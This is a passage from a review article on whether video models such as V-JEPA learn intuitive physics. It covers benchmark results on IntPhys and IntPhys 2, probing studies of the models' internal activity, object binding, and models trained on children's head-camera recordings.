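| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| GRASP | Colour constancy, solidity, collision | No reliable gain | |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| InfLevel | Gravity, solidity | No reliable gain | |

The InfLevel failures reveal little, because those videos depend on an introductory clip that V-JEPA cannot retain. The three GRASP failures are more informative. Young infants miss colour changes too, but by two and a half months they expect one object to block another and a struck object to move. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or too fast for V-JEPA's frame rate. They also suggest that a learner may need to handle objects to learn how they interact.

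The GRASP and InfLevel scores also use the best context length for each property, from 2 to 10 frames in a 16-frame window, which raises the score of any model, even one that guesses. But the untrained networks had the same advantage, so the gap between the last two columns is a better guide than the distance from 50%.

### How much video V-JEPA needed

V-JEPA's usual training set combines ten-second clips of activities such as kayaking, short clips of hands moving objects, and HowTo100M, a collection of 1.2 million instructional videos that would take about 15 years to watch. When the team trained models on each part separately, those trained on the instructional videos scored best on IntPhys, and those trained on the hand clips scored near chance. This is a little surprising, since the hand clips show objects being moved, covered and thrown. But HowTo100M is far larger than the other two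 parts, so the team also trained on small samples of it.

V-JEPA was still correct on more than 70% of pairs for every IntPhys property when trained on only 128 hours of instructional video, about 0.1% of the collection. An infant is awake for longer than that in the first month, but the comparison overstates the model's efficiency. Every version trained on the equivalent of 30 years of video, so this one repeated its 128 hours about 2,000 times. For the same total length, training on a few whole videos worked better than training on a short piece of every video, which suggests that variety of movement within a scene matters more than variety of scenes.

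Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's success to latent prediction in general, and their other experiments partly support this. A small version, with 115 million parameters, scored over 85% on IntPhys. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by about 5 points, while the score on ordinary video classification fell by about 20. The comparison with pixel prediction is weaker evidence, because it used only one pixel model, which had trained on different videos. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) later tested Cosmos, a video-generation model. They count it as a pixel model because it predicts a compressed version of the picture from which it can rebuild the pixels. Cosmos scored 85% on IntPhys, close to the 87% scored by V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2. A model can therefore do well on this benchmark without V-JEPA's kind of latent prediction.

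### Comparing pairs and judging single videos

All the results so far come from matched pairs, where the model only has to give the impossible video a higher surprise score than its possible twin. Judging a video without a twin is harder. Garrido and colleagues tested the largest V-JEPA both ways on IntPhys's private test set, which has 3,600 videos for each property, and compared it with people Riochet's team had recruited online. The table gives error rates. For single videos, the error rate is the chance that a randomly chosen possible video gets a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen impossible one.

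| Property | V-JEPA, pairs | People, pairs | V-JEPA, single videos | People, single videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.3% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Shape constancy | 0.0% | 14.5% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| Continuity | 0.1% | 30.0% | 29.7% | 38.0% |

V-JEPA ranked almost every pair correctly but made many errors on single videos. The single-video figures are based on maximum surprise, which suits that task better than the average surprise used for pairs. With average surprise, the single-video error for object permanence rises to 38%.

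The reason is that scenes differ in how hard they are to predict. A surprise score can be thought of as

S = b + v

where b is the ordinary difficulty of the scene and v is the extra error that the violation causes. The two videos in a pair have nearly the same b, so comparing them leaves only v. A fixed threshold has to cope with the variation in b as well. On the public object-permanence videos, the violation raised V-JEPA's average surprise by about 0.008, while the scores of the possible videos alone had a standard deviation of about 0.016. The differences between ordinary scenes were thus larger than the effect of breaking a law of physics.

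A small example with invented numbers shows how far the two ways of scoring can diverge:

| Scene (invented scores) | Possible video | Impossible video |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ball, blank wall | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Patterned ball, kitchen | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Ball in a garden, moving camera | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The impossible video has the higher score in every row, so the model scores 100% on pairs. Now suppose an engineer wants to flag single videos as impossible and chooses a threshold from the first scene. Any value between 0.20 and 0.25 works perfectly there, for example 0.22. But in the other two scenes it flags all four videos, so it catches both impossible ones and raises a false alarm on both possible ones. The usual measure for this task is

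balanced accuracy = ½ (share of impossible videos flagged + share of possible videos passed)

In the kitchen and the garden this comes to ½ (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as guessing. Choosing the threshold after seeing all six scores would not help much, because no threshold classifies more than four of them correctly.

Testing models on pairs of videos allows a fairer comparison with infants, because psychologists also compare infants' looking at matched events rather than classify each look. But most practical uses, such as checking whether one generated video obeys physics, require a surprise threshold for single videos. Using a threshold is also closer to what adults do, since they can tell that a ball has vanished without watching a second video for comparison.

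### A harder benchmark

V-JEPA's 98% score on IntPhys left little room to measure further progress, so Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2. It has 1,416 videos in realistic settings with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and, in many scenes, a moving camera. It tests four principles: permanence and continuity (both also in the first IntPhys), immutability (objects keep their shape and structure) and solidity (objects cannot pass through one another).

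In every test, something goes out of view, either behind an obstacle or because the camera turns away. Objects tend to stay hidden longer than in earlier benchmarks.

Each scene consists of four videos, arranged to remove easy cues. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. When a brick lies in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, and the impossible video shows it carrying straight on. When there is no brick, the ball should carry straight on, and the impossible video shows it changing course. Each movement is therefore possible in one video and impossible in another, so a model that simply found changes of course harder to predict would get one pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50%. The first IntPhys also used sets of four, so a general preference for one kind of movement could not have produced V-JEPA's 98%.

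On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA's score fell to 53.8%. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, the best of the models that Bordes and colleagues tested. People scored 96.4%, although their task was harder because they rated single videos after seeing only ten ordinary ones as preparation. The majority verdict of three people counted as the answer. People did much worse in the earlier IntPhys comparison, so V-JEPA's higher score there probably reflects a weak human baseline as much as a strong model.

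A score of 57.5% is low but probably not pure luck, since random guessing on the main set's 506 pairs would usually score within about four points of 50%. However, the team ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. For the multimodal models, the wording of the question alone made a large difference, and most did worse when given more frames.

Results for models published in 2026 are not much different. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns the changes in a video into a sequence of learned symbols and judges how likely the sequence is. The model scored 56.3% overall, but only 52.4% on the scenes with the most realistic objects and backgrounds. In *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), four open multimodal models judged whether single videos were physically possible. Their balanced accuracy was 48 to 50%, and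 one of them called nearly everything possible. Giving the models descriptions of related events and the physical rules that applied raised the scores to between 50 and 54%.

| Model or group | Score on IntPhys 2 | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | Single videos | Bordes and colleagues |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | Pairs | Bordes and colleagues |
| PhiZero | 56.3% | Pairs | Shang and colleagues |
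| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | Single videos | Bordes and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL with added rules | 54.0% | Single videos | Wang and colleagues |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | Pairs | Bordes and colleagues |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | Pairs | Bordes and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL | 49.9% | Single videos | Wang and colleagues |
| Cosmos | 49.4% | Pairs | Bordes and colleagues |

None of these scores comes from the leading multimodal models of late 2026, which are far more capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash or the small open models that Wang and colleagues used.

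V-JEPA's drop from 98% to 54% could reflect a failure to extend much the same principles to new settings, or it could reflect limited memory. The videos last about ten seconds and V-JEPA processes three or four seconds at a time, so it may no longer have any trace of an object by the time the object should reappear. Sampling the frames further apart would cover a longer stretch but make the motion jerky. Bordes and colleagues consider memory a notable cause of the poor results. As long as memory remains a likely cause, low scores on IntPhys 2 are weak evidence that a model has no expectation about hidden objects.

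### What the error responds to

The prediction error could also be large or small for reasons unrelated to physics. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, which includes V-JEPA models trained on children's head-camera recordings, plotted surprise frame by frame. The curves for the possible and impossible videos had nearly the same shape, even for pairs that the models ranked correctly. A small amount of noise could therefore determine which video had the higher average surprise.

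Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this more directly. They rendered a ball falling towards a small platform that was either solid or split by a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or continued to fall:

| Setting | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
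| Gap in the platform | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 frames of each video and predicted the other 36. The two videos in each pair had identical opening frames but different endings, so the model made the same prediction for both, and any difference in error came from the endings. The test covered 256 combinations of ball size, position, colour and camera angle.

V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both over the gap and on the solid platform. Over the gap, where stopping is impossible, the error was 0.0069 higher for the impossible ending than for the possible one, as it should be if the error measures physical surprise. On the platform, where falling through is impossible, the error was 0.0067 lower for the impossible ending. A plausible explanation is that the model predicts that a falling ball will keep falling,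 and that what is underneath has little effect on the prediction.

Someone who tested only the gap would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 understands support. This casts some doubt on the 98% for support on GRASP, since a model that is simply bad at predicting when things stop could pass any test in which hovering is always the impossible outcome. Infant studies have controls for this, such as the drawbridge trials in which the box stood out of the screen's way.

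Hristov and colleagues then set a threshold using 24 separate combinations and applied it to the 256. Balanced accuracy was 53.9% overall. It was 80.7% over the gap but 27.1% on the solid platform, much worse than guessing. The threshold flagged every ball that came to rest on the solid platform as impossible. Across both settings, it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos. This failure is worse than the one in the invented example, where each pair was at least in the right order.

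*Colour and still frames.* The team next used 192 videos without violations from Physion++, a benchmark of simulated collisions, falling dominoes and objects hitting water. When they replaced each 16-frame stretch with a single frame repeated 16 times, so that nothing moved, the average error went up. When they shifted the colours or darkened the picture throughout the stretch, the error went down, although the physical events were the same. These results need some caution because a frozen clip may be unusual compared with the videos that V-JEPA 2 trained on. Also, the encoder in this test processed the whole stretch before the predictor ran, so information about later frames could leak into the prediction. Still, a high error in such a test doesn't mean that something physically odd has happened.

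*Wrong actions.* Some models predict the next frame from both the current frame and an action, such as a push. Hristov and colleagues tested three of them, including LeWorldModel, whose surprise score rises when an object jumps to a random place. They kept the observed outcome the same but changed the action given to the model, either to no action or to a movement in the opposite direction. Error rose in all three models, so they use the action in their predictions. But changing an object's colour also raised the error. In DINO-WM, one of the three, a colour change raised it about 16 times as much as reversing an action that altered the pixels by a similar amount. An abrupt colour change may count as a violation too, since objects don't normally change colour. Even so, a high error alone doesn't show whether an object moved wrongly or only looked different.

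A model can contain physical information that its error does not reveal. To look for it, the team trained a linear classifier to sort IntPhys 2 videos into possible and impossible using V-JEPA 2's internal activity. It was right about 58% of the time on scenes it had not trained on. The same method gave 49% for VideoMAEv2 and 50% for simple statistics of colour and movement. Identifying which of four colour and brightness treatments a video had received was far easier, at 98% accuracy for V-JEPA 2. On the unaltered videos alone, V-JEPA 2's physics score fell to 55%, which is too close to the score for the simple statistics to establish an advantage.

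More flexible classifiers extract more information about whether a video is physically possible. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, trained probes at several layers and reached 73.9% with VideoMAE, an earlier version of VideoMAEv2. They used a stricter scoring rule: both possible videos in a scene must rank above both impossible ones, which guessing would achieve about one time in six. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes that judged one video at a time scored roughly 55 to 68%, and models that generate video did about as well as V-JEPA 2. Because these probes learn from labelled examples, their results show that the model contains this information, but not that it uses the information when it predicts.

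The platform experiment covers only one kind of event in one style of rendering, and Hristov and colleagues do not claim that V-JEPA 2 has no physical knowledge. They also did not test the model that scored 98% on IntPhys, where the sets of four already control for a preference for one kind of movement. That result is therefore still valid, but only for matched pairs of simple scenes.

### Does core knowledge have to be built in?

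The evidence from V-JEPA supports the conclusion that a network can learn to expect permanence, continuity and constant shape in simple scenes without any built-in idea of an object. Garrido and colleagues go further than this evidence allows when they conclude that deep learning systems don't need core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. Work on PLATO and similar models had left open the possibility that a network must first divide a scene into objects. V-JEPA's results show that it doesn't have to, at least for ranking matched videos.

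However, the core knowledge hypothesis also covers solidity. Spelke's evidence for an early system of object representation includes infants' expectation that one object cannot pass through another. V-JEPA showed no reliable gain on solidity, and in the test with a solid platform, V-JEPA 2's surprise was higher for the possible event than for the impossible one. A defender of core knowledge can fairly reply that the models have learned the part that is easiest to learn from watching, that things that disappear tend to come back, but have not yet learned how objects constrain one another.

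The failures are not good evidence for innate knowledge either. V-JEPA has a short memory, a low frame rate and no way to act on anything, and any of these could explain why it does badly with collisions and solid barriers. A later model without these limits might learn solidity with no built-in concept of objects.

The successes also don't show how infants come to have the same expectations. V-JEPA learned from instructional videos that adults filmed and edited to make events easy to follow, and the version trained on the least video went through its videos about 2,000 times. By two and a half months, infants have seen only unedited events, with blurry vision and no way to replay them.

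## What can be read from inside video models

Researchers examine a model's internal activity to find physical information that its surprise score does not reveal. Most of the models they have studied are transformers, which cut an image or video into small patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, and components called attention heads pass information between patches. V-JEPA 2 Large, for example, has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per patch.

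### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity while leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers from one layer, w holds a weight for each number, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability p between 0 and 1. To probe for physical violations, researchers run labelled videos through the model and adjust w and b until p is high for impossible videos and low for possible ones. If the probe then works on new videos, the layer contains information that separates possible from impossible videos.

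The probe may have picked up a different property that correlates with the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may succeed by recognising individual words. The model may also not use the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activity can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access.

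To test whether a model uses the information that probes can read from its activity, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the model's answer changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this with vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity of the patches that covered the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little of the count from those patches. In the final layer, probes could read the count from them, but replacing their activity no longer affected the answer.

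### A ball in a closed box

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found a very large gap in V-JEPA 2 between the information about hidden objects that can be decoded and the information the model uses. They rendered scenes in which a box closed over a ball. For the next 3.5 seconds, a linear probe on the encoder's activity could tell with 91 to 100% accuracy whether the box contained a ball. In matched scenes, the box opened again and the predictor had to fill in what was inside. The encoder's probe found a ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes when the box had been closed for half a second, and in none after longer delays.

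The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames before the box closes, so its success does not show that it could retain information about the ball from one clip to the next. The predictor had access to the same clip but barely used that information. After Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor for 3,000 steps on similar scenes, its output matched a box containing a ball in every test scene.

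The predictor's output also stopped indicating a moving ball soon after the ball went out of view. The output was closer to "ball present" than to "ball absent" in 92% of scenes at first, but in none about a quarter of a second later. The result depends partly on the test, because one of the three model sizes continued to indicate the ball for 1.1 seconds when most of the surrounding picture was also hidden, as it is during V-JEPA 2's training.

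A higher IntPhys score is not enough to show that a model has become better at keeping track of hidden objects. The extra training raised the model's score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training on similar scenes without the container task raised it just as much. Even training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to 88.7%.

### Where physical information appears

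In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. On IntPhys videos, the probes' accuracy was close to chance in the early layers and rose to about 85 to 95% roughly a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. The rise came at the same depth for object permanence, shape constancy and continuity. Probes for counting objects or classifying images did not show this rise, but a probe for detecting shuffled frames did, so this part of the network seems to combine information over time.

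To study motion more closely, the team simulated a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the model. Before that point, information about direction depended on where the ball was, so a probe trained on one half of the frame did poorly on the other half. In later layers, a probe trained on one half worked on both.

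Direction of motion also takes up many dimensions of the activity. The team trained a probe, removed the information it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. That took about 40 to 50 rounds for direction and about 20 for the possible-or-impossible judgement. Changing the activity along one probe's dimension had little effect. When the team changed it along 20 at once, a separate probe read the new direction of motion to within about 12 degrees on average. This shows how the network encodes direction, but the team measured the change only with another probe, so it does not show that the model's predictions depend on that encoding.

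Blocking attention gives better evidence about how the network computes these properties. At this depth, some attention heads mostly connect patches close together in space and time. The team blocked attention between nearby patches in these layers and trained the probes as before. R² is the share of the variation in direction that the probe explains, so 1 would be perfect.

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
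|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Both, up to 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Local attention matters for both physical tasks, but much less for recognising still images. Blocking nearby time steps reduced the possible-or-impossible judgement to chance, while direction stayed fairly easy to read, so the judgement must depend on something besides direction.

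### Five assumptions about a physics engine

A physics engine is the part of a video game that stores each object's position, velocity and other properties and updates them step by step. Joseph and colleagues list five things one might expect to find if a video model contained something similar:

| Assumption | Expected result | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities are derived in stages | Velocity appears before acceleration | Both become readable at the same depth |
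| Motion has horizontal and vertical components | These components organise the activity | Speed and direction describe it better |
| Different tasks share the same variables | Direction and the possible-or-impossible judgement overlap | They overlap no more than random subspaces would |
| Each variable is compact | A few dimensions hold direction | Direction needs dozens |
| Each object has its own slot | Motion is readable only from particular patches | Direction is readable from patches across the frame |

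The team concludes that the models use distributed features specific to each task. The results are evidence against an engine with a separate slot for each variable, but some of the five tests are weak. In the acceleration test, every ball started from rest and every clip lasted two thirds of a second. The distance travelled is then d = ½at², so a probe could recover the acceleration a from distance alone, even if the model never derived it from velocity. The second test isn't decisive either, because an engine could just as well store speed and direction.

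The most interesting result is that the dimensions that carry direction overlap little with those that carry the possible-or-impossible judgement. The average angles between them are 69 to 75 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap. This doesn't rule out that the model uses direction to make the judgement. A program could, for example, calculate a ball's direction, compare it with the expected one, and record "impossible" if they differ. That record would be the same whether the ball went left or right, so a probe for it would have nothing in common with a probe for direction.

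The number of dimensions is also a poor guide, because a brain or network can spread a variable over many cells and still use it as a single variable. Joseph and colleagues note that the primate visual cortex represents direction in a similar way, with many cells that each respond most to a different direction.

### Why the ranking of models changes

Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA, which predicts latent representations; VideoMAE, which reconstructs masked pixels; and LTX-Video, which generates video by gradually removing noise. They found that the best model depended on the probe. With VideoMAE, they reached 73.9% on IntPhys 2.

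The linear probe and a small neural network (MLP) received an average over all the patches in a clip. An attention probe received the patches separately and could relate them across time. The IntPhys 2 scores again count whole scenes, not single videos. The second benchmark was adapted from Minimal Video Pairs, which contains pairs of nearly identical videos with opposite answers. The probe had to label both videos in a pair correctly, and guessing would do so 25% of the time. The table gives each model's percentage score at its best layer.

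| Model | IntPhys 2: linear | MLP | Attention | Pairs: linear | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

VideoMAE ranks last on IntPhys 2 with a linear probe and first with an attention probe. Averaging the patches for the linear probe discards most of the information about where and when something happened, which probably lowers some models' scores more than others'. A linear probe's score therefore depends on how easily the probe can extract a model's information as well as how much information the model contains.

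Chance also affects the scores. The IntPhys 2 test set has only 51 scenes, so each one is worth about two percentage points. V-JEPA 2's score of 66.0% had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three training runs. Among encoders of equal size, most differences between V-JEPA and VideoMAE were not statistically significant.

The 95.0% for V-JEPA is impressive but needs careful interpretation. Most of the pairs come from InfLevel and GRASP, where V-JEPA's own surprise score ranked only 62% and 66% of pairs correctly. The probe had the advantage of learning from about 3,000 labelled pairs showing the same kinds of violation. It failed when the team trained it with random labels, so flexibility alone doesn't explain its success. But it still got about 72% of pairs right when the frames of the test videos were shuffled, which means that much of what it relies on is visible without the order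 of events.

### Binding patches into objects

To represent an object, a network also has to group the parts of a scene that belong to it, which psychologists call binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested image models by asking a probe whether two patches belonged to the same object. Their best probe computed

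p = σ(xᵀWy + b)

where x and y are the lists of numbers for the two patches and W weights every combination of a number from x with a number from y. With DINOv2, a self-supervised image model, the probe was 90.2% accurate. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%. With a model trained by masked pixel reconstruction, it reached only 76.3%.

DINOv2 appears to use this information. When Li and colleagues shuffled the relevant part of the activity between patches, a score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the model's training error rose. They say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

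The information is also less like a concept of an individual object than one might conclude from the 90%. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) used similar probes on DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. The farther apart two patches of the same object were, the less likely the probe was to assign them to the same object. For large objects in DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.74 for the closest patches to 0.50 for the most distant. The probe also confused two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points more often than two objects of different classes. So the probe partly detects that both patches show a chair, for example, rather than that they show the same chair.

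Binding also includes matching features to objects, such as knowing that a scene contains a red square and a blue circle rather than a blue square and a red circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* that DINOv2's single summary of an image holds 48.5% of this information, while the full set of patches holds at least 92.2%. A system that receives only the summary could therefore mix up which features belong to which object, even when the patches contain that information.

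Image models and infants seem to group parts by different cues. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) found attention heads that follow a continuous outline from patch to patch. Switching these heads off often harmed binding more for whole shapes than for scrambled ones. The four-month-olds who watched a rod move behind a block relied on the shared motion of its ends rather than their alignment. A model that learns from still images can't use motion as a cue.

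Grouping the visible parts of an object is not enough for object permanence, even in systems with a separate slot for each object. Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) report in *iSEE* that one such system, Slot-Contrast, returned a reappearing object to its original slot after only 32% of occlusions. Their own system, which learns from where objects reappear, did so after 86%.

### One concept or many partial detectors

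These results suggest that current video models have many partial detectors rather than one concept of an object. The models do best on constancy. In the middle layers of V-JEPA 2, a probe can read a ball's direction wherever the ball is. Singal also found that partly covering an object did not weaken binding after accounting for object size.

Video models are weaker at extending a concept to new situations. Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2's predictor on simulated scenes of moving objects, none of which included containers. It learned to track hidden balls, whether moving or still, but predicted a ball inside a closed box in at most 18% of scenes. A general understanding that hidden objects persist would cover boxes without separate training. But infants also learn about screens, containers and tubes at different ages, so this failure does not distinguish the model from a young infant.

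The different kinds of violation may share some features. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) trained a separate probe on VideoMAE for each of the three principles in IntPhys. The probe for object permanence lay about 76 degrees from each of the other two, which is closer than random directions usually are in 768 dimensions. Each probe was trained on at most 120 videos, so the angles are rough estimates.

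The clearest negative result comes from testing whether a model uses the information it encodes. V-JEPA 2's encoder had information about the ball in the box, but its predictor mostly did not use it. A probe on the encoder alone would have suggested that the model had object permanence.

### Mental simulation or separate rules in people

Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall by running a rough mental simulation, much like a physics engine. Others think people rely on different rules for different situations. In the 1970s, Robert Siegler found that young children judge a balance scale by the number of weights on each side and ignore their distance from the centre. Many adults draw the water in a tilted glass with a sloping surface, which is hard to explain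 if they simulate what water does. Several reviews treat the two accounts as ends of a continuum.

Joseph and colleagues interpret their results as favouring the rule-based account. But how compactly a network stores a variable doesn't show whether it simulates. A rule such as "a box stays up if more than half of its base is supported" needs only one compact variable, while a simulation could run on variables spread over thousands of cells. The models' uneven success across kinds of event is better evidence that they use separate rules, and the order in which infants learn about support suggests that infants do too. But an infant with a working simulation could make the same mistakes if the simulation left out a property such as an object's height.

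Researchers could test this more directly with a video model. They could change the direction of motion encoded in the model's internal activity and measure whether its prediction error on the next frames changes as it should if the model is running a simulation.

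## Models trained on what children see

Video from a child's viewpoint is messier than the instructional videos used to train V-JEPA. The picture swings whenever the child turns, hands and furniture block the view, and the same few rooms appear every day. If a network can learn about objects from no more of this video than a child sees, it is harder to argue that a child's experience contains too little information to learn from.

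### Recordings from children's homes

Most of this research uses two collections of head-camera recordings, SAYCam and BabyView. For SAYCam, three children known as S, A and Y each wore a camera for about two hours a week. BabyView is newer and covers many more children. A team at Princeton instead put fixed cameras and microphones in the main rooms of family homes for its First 1,000 Days project.

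| Collection | Children | Ages | Amount | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAYCam | 3 | 6 to 31 months | 472 hours | Head |
| BabyView (2025.1 release) | 34 | 5 months to 5 years | 868 hours | Head |
| First 1,000 Days | 15 | Birth to about 33 months | 12 to 14 hours a day | Fixed in rooms |

At ten waking hours a day, SAYCam amounts to about 47 days of experience and BabyView to about 87, roughly what a three-month-old has had. The amount of video is therefore realistic or even low. The ages are less realistic, because the recordings begin at five or six months, when infants already expect a hidden box to stop a screen. Models trained on these recordings learn from the view of an older child, who can sit up, crawl and pick things up.

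The Princeton recordings start at birth and leave out much less of the day, but they don't show the child's own view. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) uses them to model how eight of the children learned speech. The team trained a separate learner on the speech around each child, day by day, and counted a sequence of sounds as a word once the learner could reliably predict it. The learners' vocabularies grew at about the same pace as the children's, with three settings that varied from child to child. The learners received no video, so they learned which sounds go together but not what the words refer to. The team also replaced the noisy recordings with a clean synthetic voice.

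### Object categories and actions

*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) was the first study to find that self-supervised networks could learn useful visual categories from SAYCam. After a network was trained on the raw video, a linear readout could distinguish common things in the child's surroundings, including examples the network had not been trained on.

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, gave networks nine tests of recognising or outlining things. They expressed each network's score as a percentage of what the same kind of network achieved after training on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. Networks trained on SAYCam averaged 70%, about the same as those trained on a tenth of ImageNet, while an untrained network got 19%. Training on the recordings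 of child S alone also gave 70%. Two hundred hours of adult head-camera video gave 66%, and the same length of YouTube clips gave 75%. The standard errors were about seven points, so the differences between the video sources are too small to show that a child's viewpoint helps or hurts.

The SAYCam networks showed less constancy than the ImageNet network. They depended more on the background and were worse at recognising an object against a new background. Networks trained on small samples of ImageNet were also less focused on objects. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may need to see objects against many different backgrounds before it can separate the two.

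Still images contain no movement, so they are a poor source for learning about actions. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a video model to predict masked pixels in the 194 hours of video from child S. They then fine-tuned it on 50 labelled clips for each of 174 actions, such as pouring something into something. They counted an answer as correct if the right action was among the model's five best guesses, which would happen 3% of the time by chance. The model was correct 36% of the time for ten simple actions whose verbs most children say by 30 months, and 43% of the time for the other actions, perhaps because those actions are more specific.

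A model trained on 200 hours of YouTube clips did about equally well, and one that used only still frames did much worse, so the task does depend on motion. However, before the model received any labelled clips, its internal activity hardly grouped clips by action, which means a good part of its later accuracy depended on the labelled examples. Orhan and colleagues estimate that a hundred times more video of the same kind would raise accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

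### Words

In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network to match what one SAYCam child saw with what people were saying at the time. From 61 hours of video, the network learned to connect some words with the right objects. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) calls this work pioneering but says that questions remain about how robust and general such learning is.

Lin and colleagues' own results with BabyView are much less encouraging. They trained two kinds of model on its video and speech, then had them match words and sentences with pictures. The models scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The better design scored 56.1% after training on instructional videos and 66.5% after training on captioned photographs.

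A likely reason is that people often talk to children about things that are not in view. Lin and colleagues measured how much better words matched their own picture than a random one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and BabyView 0.01. To test whether this matters, they gave some of the photographs the wrong captions. The test score fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when three quarters of the captions were wrong, and to chance when all of them were. Children learn words from such speech anyway, possibly by following a speaker's gaze and pointing, which these models were not designed to do.

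### V-JEPA trained on SAYCam

Recognising a cup or its name doesn't require any expectation about what the cup will do. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* tests such expectations directly, by training V-JEPA on SAYCam and measuring its surprise on IntPhys 2, where people score 96%:

| Model | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
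| V-JEPA 2 | Internet video, 1.73 million hours | 52% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Instructional video, 128 hours | 54% |

The SAYCam model scored exactly at chance on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 3,000 times as much video, did hardly better, so the result does not show that video from a child's viewpoint is worse to learn from than other video. IntPhys 2 is too hard for all four models. The model trained on 128 hours of instructional video did well on the first IntPhys, so testing the SAYCam model on that easier benchmark would have been more informative.

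The study's explanation is that video may not be enough, because children can compare what they see with how they have just moved. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. SAYCam also captures only a small fraction of a child's visual experience. BabyView's cameras also record the child's head movements, so a future model could learn from both video and movement.

### Predicting a frame from a few patches

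Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much better results from head-camera video by changing both how they trained the model and how they got answers from it. "Zero-shot" means the model performs a task without any training or labelled examples for it.

Their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) receives two frames of a video, 0.15 to 0.45 seconds apart, each divided into 1,024 small patches. It gets the whole first frame but only a random 10% of the second, about 102 patches, and predicts the rest:

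f̂₂ = Ψ(f₁, 10% of f₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two frames, Ψ is the network and f̂₂ is its prediction. Training reduces the average squared difference between the pixels of f̂₂ and f₂.

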